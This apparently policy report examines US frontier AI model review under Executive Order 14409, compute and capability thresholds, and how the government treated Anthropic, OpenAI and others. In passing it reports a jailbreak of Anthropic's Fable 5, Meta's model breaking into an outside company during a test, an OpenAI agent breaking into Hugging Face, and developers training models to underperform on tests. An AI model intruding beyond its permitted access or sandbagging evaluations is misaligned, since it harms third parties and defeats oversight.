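# One capability threshold for all AI developers: effects of frontier model review on smaller firms and open-weight publishers

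## What frontier model review is and which developers it could reach

Frontier model review is a government or government-approved examination of a highly capable AI model, usually before release. Examiners look for abilities that could do serious harm if misused, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. US agencies did some of this before 2026. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had agreements with two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, for access to their major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not include every company at the frontier, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which ties review to a capability threshold, a level of tested ability above which a model qualifies regardless of who built it.

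Applying the same threshold to every developer would raise the questions of whose models the government would review, who would bear the burden, and whether officials would treat companies alike. Most of the companies that argue about this have money at stake. A leading laboratory may gain if review also slows its challengers, while a challenger may gain if its own models fall just below the threshold.

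### Models, weights and forms of release

In this report, a model is a program of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude. Its behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts little by little until the output becomes useful. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Training compute is the amount of calculation that training takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

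The developer of a closed model controls it by keeping the weights private and running the service through which people use it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute says that publishers of these models permanently lose the ability to monitor use, ban users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model. The institute also lists benefits: users can host the model privately, adapt it to their own tasks and rely on a base that no provider can change or discontinue, and some safety research needs the weights.

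For review, the main difference between closed and open-weight models is timing. If officials find a problem in a closed model after launch, its developer can still switch it off. With an open-weight model, a finding can change who has the model only if it comes before publication. A licence does not change this. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires certain businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement, but a criminal with a copy can ignore that requirement.

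Many models are also built from other models. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, which can add abilities or remove safeguards, and with open weights anyone with the skill and hardware can do it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes distillation as training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. This transfers ability at lower cost. Researchers at Graphistry, which ran a security evaluation of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, suggested that its developer, Z.ai, may have distilled it illegally from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The suggestion remains unproven, and Z.ai did not answer a request for comment, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). If distillation on that scale works, a developer can reach a high capability without a leading laboratory's training budget.

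### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Section 3 of the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) covers frontier models. It gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up the system: the Treasury, the Department of War through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its cyber-defence agency, CISA.

The officials' first task, in section 3(a), is a classified process for benchmarking "the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". They use it to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Only cyber ability counts, so a model that was very good at biology but poor at hacking would fall below the threshold. Section 3 gives no figure for training compute or company revenue and does not distinguish between open and closed weights.

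The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. It is somewhat unclear what "such a determination" covers, since the sentence before it concerns the threshold and not any particular model. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu takes the director to be responsible for both setting the standard and applying it to each model, and objects that nobody outside would be in a position to catch errors. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, which advises technology companies, also expects the director to decide on individual models. It warns that developers will have little means of contesting the result because the record is secret, the order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities", and agencies share their assessments only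 "as appropriate".

Under the order's text, developers cannot opt out of the designation. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, wrote in a post quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." In practice, however, the agency needs a copy of a model, or at least a way to query it, to test it. The order contains no procedure for obtaining an unreleased model from a developer who refuses, so the label is hardest to avoid once a model is on the market.

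Section 3(b) sets out voluntary steps for developers. They can ask the government whether a model still under development would qualify. If it would, they can give the government access to it, subject to protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property and against leaks by insiders. They can also work with officials to select "trusted partners", who receive the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Anthropic had already done something similar on its own initiative when it held back its Claude Mythos model and gave a preview to 150 organisations and experts in cyber defence. The order contains no criteria for choosing partners, which matters commercially because a partner can use a leading model before its competitors do.

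Under the order, developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", though press summaries often shorten this to 30 days "before release". The public gets the model later still. A developer that gave the government the full 30 days and its partners another month would reach ordinary customers about two months after handing the model over. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, lists this provision among the notable changes from the May draft, which had a 90-day window and which Trump rejected hours before a planned signing. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the cut would let laboratories comply "without delaying new model releases". This may prove true for a company that can fit the review into its final preparations for launch, but it depends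 on how long the partner stage lasts, which the order does not limit.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement anyway without invoking a statute, which the order does not do. The disclaimer applies only to section 3, however, and does not limit the government's other powers. Wilson Sonsini noted that a model labelled "covered" would be a strong candidate for export controls, the rules that restrict what companies may supply to foreigners. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Developers also cannot sue under the order, because section 5(c) rules out any right enforceable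 in court.

The Congressional Research Service says a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials draw the criteria too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the risks. The criteria are still hard to judge from outside because the White House finished the detailed framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). One industry source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government's working definition of a covered model was, in effect, "you know what I mean".

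### Five kinds of developer

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the leading closed laboratories. The Center for American Progress, an advocacy group critical of the administration, says in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that they have a clear lead in advanced models. Any capability threshold that covers at least one developer will therefore cover these three. They already deal with government testers, and they can spread the cost of a review over very large revenues.

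Meta is a large follower, meaning a company with ample money and computing power whose models trail the leaders'. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, relays an account of a cybersecurity test in which a contractor's mistake gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 access to the internet. The model found a vulnerability in an outside company's service, broke in and made unauthorised changes. A follower's model could therefore be well behind the best and still cross a threshold that officials had set with real attacks in mind.

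Some laboratories have plenty of funding but little revenue. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist until this summer, left with three senior colleagues to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate the cycle of experiments in science and engineering. Nolan reports that it has seed money from Radical Ventures, Khosla Ventures and Google's parent, Alphabet, which is also supplying computing resources for at least the first year. A company this new has the sales of a small start-up, but its staff and access to hardware suggest that it is not a typical one. Nobody can yet test what its models will do.

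Smaller laboratories, such as France's Mistral, have far less revenue and AI spending than the leaders, whatever their models can do. Under the present US arrangement, the immediate difficulty for such firms is a lack of information. Officials briefed only a handful of companies on the August framework, and Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported an industry worry that the others may not volunteer for review because they know too little about it. However, sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) in August that companies with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework, so many may never need to volunteer.

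Open-weight publishers include the Chinese companies Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK institute jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 (CAISI, 2026). In a simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test with 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. The tests were preliminary and the network had no active defenders, but the results put Kimi K3 well behind the frontier and ahead of GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of the month before.

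These five kinds overlap, because size, capability and form of release are separate properties. Nvidia, for example, is among the most valuable companies in the world and publishes open-weight models. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights within weeks. The two institutes tested it before the weights were published, when it was in effect still a closed model.

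Open-weight models also catch up with earlier closed models over time. On the UK institute's short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model that Anthropic had released four months earlier, while on longer simulated attacks the lag was closer to seven months. The institute thinks its methods slightly understate what open-weight models can do. In October, *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, put the lag at six to seven months for a newer Z.ai model, GLM-5.3. On any of these estimates, a threshold set at the level of today's best closed models and then left unchanged would probably reach an open-weight publisher within a year.

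### What "industry-wide" can mean

People who call for an industry-wide rule may be asking for any of three things, and a government can grant one without the others.

Under a common trigger, every model above the threshold qualifies for review, whoever made it and however they release it. The text of Executive Order 14409 comes close to this, since its only criterion is the cyber benchmark. The August framework moved away from it by covering only closed models, Axios reported, so a closed model could qualify for review while an open-weight model with the same score would not. Nolan found that some open-weight developers feared their exclusion would lead customers to prefer closed models that seemed "government-approved", while other observers thought companies trying to catch up would benefit from having fewer obstacles.

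Another is the same duties, so that every developer whose model qualifies must hand over access, wait, keep records and correct faults. Duties can be uniform without any capability trigger. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that in September 2026 the leaders of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. According to The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026), all six have the same deadlines, including 31 December for hiring an auditor and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards. Anthropic and Nvidia thus have identical commitments although their businesses are very different, and a laboratory that did not sign has none, however capable its models.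 The same duties can also burden some developers more than others. A 30-day wait is an inconvenience to a company with dozens of products but may be a serious matter for one whose only product is delayed.

The remaining sense is that officials treat like cases alike when they decide, based on the results, whether to let a release go ahead, ask for a delay or restrict access. Lee (2026) wrote in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that a big question after the June action against Anthropic was whether the government had singled the company out or was starting a policy for the whole industry. A shared threshold cannot settle that, because a government can test every model against one benchmark and still be lenient with a favoured company. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical president who blocks one company's model but allows one from a competitor in which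 his family has invested.

Different decisions do not prove favouritism, however. Two models with equal scores may pose different risks if only one has strong safeguards, or if only one developer can withdraw its model. For a review rule, selective treatment means different decisions about similar risks without a stated reason that justifies the difference. To detect it, a company needs to know roughly how its rival's model scored and why officials decided as they did. It may learn neither under a classified benchmark with assessments shared "as appropriate".

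## How the US government treated individual companies in 2026

Within four weeks of signing the June order, the Trump administration had forced two Anthropic models off the market, asked OpenAI to hold back a new model and pressed Meta to submit its models for testing. It used a different method each time and had published no standard connecting the three decisions. Much of the demand for a single rule comes from these decisions.

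| Company | Date (2026) | Instrument | Reason given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February and March | Presidential order to federal agencies, then a Pentagon "supply chain risk" designation | Refusal of the Pentagon's contract terms | Loss of federal business; court challenge |
| Anthropic | 12 June | Export-control letter | National security; officials spoke of a way round the safeguards | Worldwide shutdown of two models; return on 1 July |
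| OpenAI | Late June | Request from two White House offices | "Mythos-like" capability | Limited preview on 26 June; general release on 9 July |
| Meta | June | Public pressure to join voluntary testing | Need to evaluate abilities and vulnerabilities | Attendance at the August briefing |
| Google | July | Voluntary early access | None needed | Government access to a cyber model before release |
| xAI | September | Voluntary accord | None needed | Signature alongside five other companies |

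### Anthropic: from a contract dispute to an export-control letter

The conflict with Anthropic began over military contracts. The Pentagon wanted its AI vendors to let it use their models "for any lawful purpose", and Anthropic asked for exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's models. In early March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which required the military to give up the models and barred defence contractors from using them on government work (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic is fighting the designation in federal court. The dispute was about contract terms, not what any model could do in a cyberattack, but it has affected how people interpret later events.

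Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the two models that Anthropic withdrew in June, are the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a limited group of users and sold Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block tasks such as hunting for software vulnerabilities. A sufficiently broad jailbreak, or technique for getting around these safeguards, would give any paying Fable customer the hacking abilities of Mythos.

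At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive to cut off every foreign national's access to both models. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Officials had described a jailbreak to the company, but only verbally. Anthropic said the technique essentially meant asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that the demonstration found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

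Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the jailbreak report apparently came from Amazon. It also cites an Axios report in which an official said the administration had first tried, and failed, to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. This reason differs from the jailbreak because Anthropic could repair a safeguard but could do little about the government's defences.

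The restriction ended in stages. About two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick wrote again to drop the licence requirement for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Both models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the government had worked with Anthropic in the meantime to strengthen the models' security.

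### Why a letter about foreigners shut the models down for everyone

Most export controls apply to categories of goods and technology listed in published rules. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can also send a single company a private "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item it could previously export without one.

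Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic. *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, from Cyber Security News, gives the letter's legal basis as section 744.22(b) of the export regulations and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the licence requirement covered exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The law firm called the extension of export controls to AI models unprecedented.

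The bureau can issue such a letter quickly. Ordinary licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review, but the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that an "is informed" letter needs no formal sign-off from them, S&P Global reports. This speed is useful if a dangerous model is already publicly available, but the drawback is that no other department has to agree that the danger is real.

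CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order Anthropic to shut the models down for Americans. The company did so because it saw no other way to comply. Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export", so blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough. Anthropic would have had to determine every user's nationality and lock out some of its own engineers.

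Many users also never log in to Anthropic, because their employer's software sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that the controls could extend to internal tools and autonomous agents that pass work to a restricted model. Anthropic would therefore have depended on thousands of business customers to check their staff's nationality, and it had no time to arrange this.

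Transformer argues that the government knew all this and used export controls to remove Fable for everyone. The official's account partly supports this, since a pause in the release would have affected American customers as much as foreign ones. If Transformer is right, the government used a trade rule because no law allowed it to stop a domestic release.

The trade rule may not apply to Anthropic's service, because customers send text and get text back without ever receiving the weights. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls it unsettled whether a provider has "exported" anything when a person abroad types a prompt and reads the reply. Anthropic said it disagreed with the directive but complied the same evening.

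### OpenAI, Meta, Google and xAI

In the last week of June, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick, who had signed the Anthropic letter two weeks earlier, discussed GPT-5.6 with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

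OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened a preview for partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company said it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, then ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

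When Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that decisions on the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies" and that any testing was voluntary. This is the government's main answer to the charge that it runs a licensing system, and it matches the text of the June order.

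It is less convincing as a description of OpenAI's position that week. The Commerce Department had just taken a rival's best product off the market, and the Center for American Progress argues that this precedent makes every later request carry an implicit threat. A lawsuit also brought to light an index of withheld government documents, which lists 28 messages to AI laboratories, the earliest from 25 June. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the messages as identifying trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". The index does not identify the laboratories, and clearing customers for a preview is not the same as approving a general release, but officials were evidently doing more than giving advice.

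Meta had not joined the testing programme when, on 24 June, the White House called on it to submit its models for review, as OpenAI, Google and others had already done (Hale, 2026, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*). Reports of the episode mention no legal order or delay to a Meta product. Six weeks later Meta attended the White House briefing on the new framework, and Nolan reported that the companies present had agreed to the arrangement.

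Google seems to have had the least trouble with the government. It commented on a draft of the framework alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, and on 21 July it said that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model ahead of release. A July summary by Axios named only Anthropic and OpenAI as companies that had been forced to limit their most powerful new models. Google may have avoided trouble because its models were less capable at hacking, because it co-operated early or because officials viewed it more favourably. The public record does not show which explanation is correct.

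Even less information is available about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that xAI signed the September accord, but that accord concerns how companies police themselves. It does not indicate whether officials tested an xAI model before release or what they found. Determining whether the government treats its critics and friends alike would require that information for xAI and Google as well as Anthropic.

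### Did the government single out Anthropic?

Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the jailbreak had made Fable do, and that defenders used this ability every day. No export control applied to GPT-5.5. If Anthropic is right, the jailbreak it reviewed added little risk beyond what available models already made possible. Anthropic also warned that recalling every developer's models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry, because no developer can yet prevent all such jailbreaks.

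The comparison is weaker than it looks because it covers only what the jailbreak had produced so far, while officials may have been worried about what it could produce next. A technique that exposes trivial flaws in one codebase might expose serious ones in another, in which case the relevant ability is that of Mythos, the unrestricted model. Anthropic had itself argued that Mythos was too dangerous to release broadly. "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand," the security researcher Peter Girnus wrote in a post that Kahn quotes. Much of what outsiders know about the jailbreak also comes from the statement by Anthropic, which had a stake in how the incident was seen because it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing that same month.

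GPT-5.6 is a better comparison than GPT-5.5 because officials put it in the same class as Mythos. They restricted it too, which counts against the idea that the June action was only about Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser who has criticised its treatment of Anthropic, wrote after the shutdown that he could not tell whether it was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". By 26 June he was describing a general system. He wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had in effect created involuntary preapproval for frontier models, citing both Fable and GPT-5.6.

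The government did not treat Anthropic and OpenAI equally. It issued Anthropic a binding order that withdrew a product from hundreds of millions of people, but only asked OpenAI to postpone a launch. One possible justification is that OpenAI had been previewing its model to officials since before the Fable shutdown and agreed to wait, whereas Anthropic, according to the official, would not pause. Anthropic says it spent the weeks before launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms, for thousands of hours in total. Both accounts could be true, since a company can co-operate with testing and still refuse a later request to stop. Anthropic's statement does not mention such a request.

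The administration is clearly hostile to Anthropic. David Sacks, the White House adviser, had accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had also publicly attacked it. Transformer argues that this history makes it hard to tell whether safety or dislike drove the decision. Even the Center for American Progress, which thinks the administration deserves little benefit of the doubt, accepts that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

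Kessler defends the decision as "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call. When a questioner pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was CAISI's role. To check his account, an outsider would need to see CAISI's assessment of Fable and GPT-5.5's results on the same tasks. It would also help to know what officials asked of Anthropic before 12 June and which improvements persuaded them to lift the restriction.

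The available evidence suggests that the government applied no published standard and used its harshest measure against a company it was already fighting. This is a good reason to want a rule, but it does not prove that the fight caused the decision. The similar concern over GPT-5.6 makes a purely personal motive less likely.

### The August framework

The framework that the June order called for could have replaced these improvised decisions with a stated test. The White House said on 3 August that it had met its deadline but would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. Outsiders know about the framework mainly from people who attended a staff-level briefing the next day.

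Axios's sources said a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either of the last two conditions. "State of the art" could mean the best model in the world, which would limit it to one or two companies at any time, or anything close to the best, which might include Meta and several others. A developer whose model is a few months behind the leaders cannot tell whether it qualifies. National security risk is even harder to predict, because the developer may not learn what worries the government until after the tests. The June order at least uses a cyber benchmark, although a secret one. The reported definition adds two judgements that officials could make differently for different companies without breaking any rule.

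Officials encouraged companies to share models close to launch rather than early versions. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access. Nolan takes this to include the developer's own staff, who often use a new model internally before its release. Officials from several offices carry out the review, so no single agency is answerable for the result. The final text has no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release, according to Axios, even though an OpenAI agent had recently broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

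Accounts of who attended differ. Forlini's sources listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies". Nolan's source said only a handful of companies attended, and Semafor found that the White House had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of these conversations. Some small firms may well have attended while most did not. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft before the deadline. This gave the leading laboratories a further advantage, although a White House official told Axios that the administration was engaging with "many more" companies than those three. Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, so even they have had to work partly from memory.

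Smaller laboratories find it hard to plan because they do not know whether their next model will qualify for review, how to approach the government if it does, or who will see the model. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan that they were unsure whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to. Firms that attended the briefing can schedule their launches around the review, but those that did not may only learn about the process when officials call. People outside the industry also criticised the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

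In early September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House to ask for the AI review framework to be published. The effort was led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for enforceable federal rules on advanced AI. According to the summary in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), they argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest laboratories while everyone else works without knowing what the framework says. Groups that want much stricter review could sign the same letter as groups that want almost none, because none of them can judge a text they have not read.

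The administration said little publicly to defend withholding the material. An official told Axios in August that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. Withholding some of the material is reasonable, because developers could train their models to do well or badly on published test questions, and a list of trusted partners could reveal a company's customers. Neither concern obviously applies to the definition of a covered model or to the steps of the procedure.

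Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes what it sees as abuses of presidential power, sued the government on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request federal records. It sought the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but on 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total.

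The accompanying index lists the framework as a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government relied partly on the exemption for classified national security information to withhold it, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. It cited a draft of the executive order from May as the scheme's legal authority, and withheld that draft too. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these grounds in the documents it reviewed.

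In *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal journal *Lawfare* on 13 October, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system". Conner wrote that it was still unclear, among other things, which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress analysis, so the two pieces present one critic's case and are not independent findings.

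The administration has been more open about the separate September accord. Its AI task force and company leaders agreed on the accord's first deadlines on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The accord is nonbinding and does not define a covered model, so a developer outside the briefings still has no published test for whether its models are covered.

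## Choosing what the threshold measures

Executive Order 14409 defines a covered frontier model by how well it does in cyber tests. Most legislators who have faced the same question chose the amount of computation used to train the model, which is easier to measure. In the United States, they usually add a test of the developer's revenue or spending. A rule can also depend on how the developer releases the model, as the August framework reportedly does. The choice matters most for smaller firms and open-weight publishers, because a small firm can have a stronger model than a rich one.

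### Tested capability

A capability threshold comes closest to measuring what worries officials. If they fear that a model could break into a power company's network, testers can see whether it breaks into a simulated one.

A U.S. Senate bill (2026), which Senator Mark Warner posted in July, defines the models it covers by capability. The definition includes any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit high levels of performance" at tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public health. It sets no figure for compute or revenue. Because it includes models that "could be modified", a developer can't avoid the rule by adding a safeguard that users can remove. That wording also makes the definition very broad, because further training could make almost any large model better at hacking, and the definition does not specify how much modification counts.

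The main practical drawback of a capability threshold is that nobody knows a model's score until there is a model to test. A developer can forecast the score from its earlier models and from partly trained versions, but a company planning a launch a year ahead can't be sure whether it will need a review. Officials also have to know that a model exists before they can test it, which is easy with OpenAI and much harder with a start-up they have never heard of.

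A developer that wants a low score can submit a version that refuses dangerous tasks, withhold useful tools from the testers, or train the model to do badly on tasks the developer expects in the test. Even without such manipulation, tests can miss abilities that nobody thought to test, such as biology under the US order, and abilities that appear only when users give the model better tools. They can also trigger review of a model that poses little danger in practice because its safeguards work and its developer monitors its use.

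### Training compute

Developers can estimate the training compute of most language models as roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a word or part of a word. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

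Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The 10²⁶ threshold used in American laws is about 11 times the model's compute. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so Kimi K3's parameter count alone is not enough to work out how much compute Moonshot used.

The cost is also easy to estimate. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a single training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $14 million, and one of 10²⁶ FLOP about $140 million. Better chips lower these figures.

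Compute's main advantage is that developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. They can plan for the rule, and officials can get notice months before the model exists. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, an expert group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom, found compute the most attractive of the measures based on development cost. The group nevertheless advised lawmakers to combine it with other measures for most purposes.

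The group objects to using compute alone because the danger depends on what a model can do, rather than on how much compute was used to train it. The relationship between the two keeps changing. Better training methods get more ability from the same compute, and developers can improve a finished model's answers by letting it reason longer on each question, which adds nothing to the training total. Distillation weakens the relationship further. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that it is "a much more compute-efficient process than training models from scratch" and can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress this, since rivals may be distilling its models, but the technical point is widely accepted.

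A developer near the threshold can also stop just short of it, or leave later stages of training out of its compute count. Some rules try to prevent such omissions. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines count the compute a developer uses to generate artificial training data. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other substantial modifications.

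A compute threshold can also cover harmless models. A wasteful training run produces a weaker model than an efficient run that uses the same amount of compute. The FRONTIER Act avoids some of these mistakes by covering only "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and people can adapt to many tasks. The bill would not cover a weather model, however much compute it used.

### Revenue and spending

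Revenue shows roughly whether a company can afford to comply and how widely people use its products, but it is a poor measure of what the company's models can do. Spending on AI is a somewhat better measure, because leading laboratories spend most of their money on the research and computing power that make models capable.

The California group considered thresholds based on a developer's general features, such as its number of employees, and found them generally undesirable. A small AI company can build a very powerful model, while a large company in another industry may train only models that pose little risk. This is a strong argument against using revenue or headcount, but a weaker one against using AI spending, which is closer to the development costs that the group preferred.

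The FRONTIER Act's sponsors see size thresholds as a way to spare start-ups. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Representative Scott Franklin said that tying coverage to large AI investments "avoids one-size-fits-all mandates". His argument is about the cost of compliance and does not answer the group's point that a small company's model may be just as dangerous.

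Financial figures also arrive late. California's law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a fast-growing company can release a powerful model before it meets the revenue threshold. The FRONTIER Act uses figures from the previous 36 months, recalculated on the first day of each month. This is more up to date, but a developer's status can change in any month even if its models do not.

A developer could evade a size test by putting its model in a small subsidiary, so both laws add up the figures of affiliated companies. But the FRONTIER Act's definition of an affiliate appears to contain a drafting mistake. It mentions only companies that control one another "through an intermediary", so read literally, it would exclude a parent that owns its subsidiary directly.

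Investors are harder to account for because an investor without control is not an affiliate. Alphabet's revenue would therefore not count towards the total of Discovery Loop, the start-up it supports. The bill also defines AI spending as amounts "paid or incurred", so if an investor gave a start-up free computing time, the start-up might train a very expensive model while recording little spending.

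### Form of release

A rule based on the form of release depends on who can control copies of the model afterwards. This is often uncertain until the day of publication, because a developer can change its plans. It can also release a model in stages, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. A developer could do this to avoid a rule, though there is no sign that Moonshot did.

This trigger works badly on its own. A rule for open-weight models would cover a small, harmless model published by a student but leave out the strongest closed models in the world. The August framework reportedly covers only closed models, which gives a developer that wants to avoid review a reason to publish its weights.

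The British law firm Mishcon de Reya argues in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) that testing above a capability threshold is easier to justify in law than any rule tied to openness, because regulators usually care about foreseeable harm. It points out that the models that broke into Hugging Face in July were closed OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards. The firm has a stake in this because it uses open-weight models to work on privileged material that can't leave its systems.

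Developers and security experts dispute how much risk open weights add, but a rule can take account of the form of release without using it as the threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing the weights of an existing model counts as a "substantial modification", which requires a new transparency report. The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not the most capable ones. In both cases, another measure determines whether the rule covers a model, and the form of release affects only what the developer then has to do.

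### What the laws and bills cover

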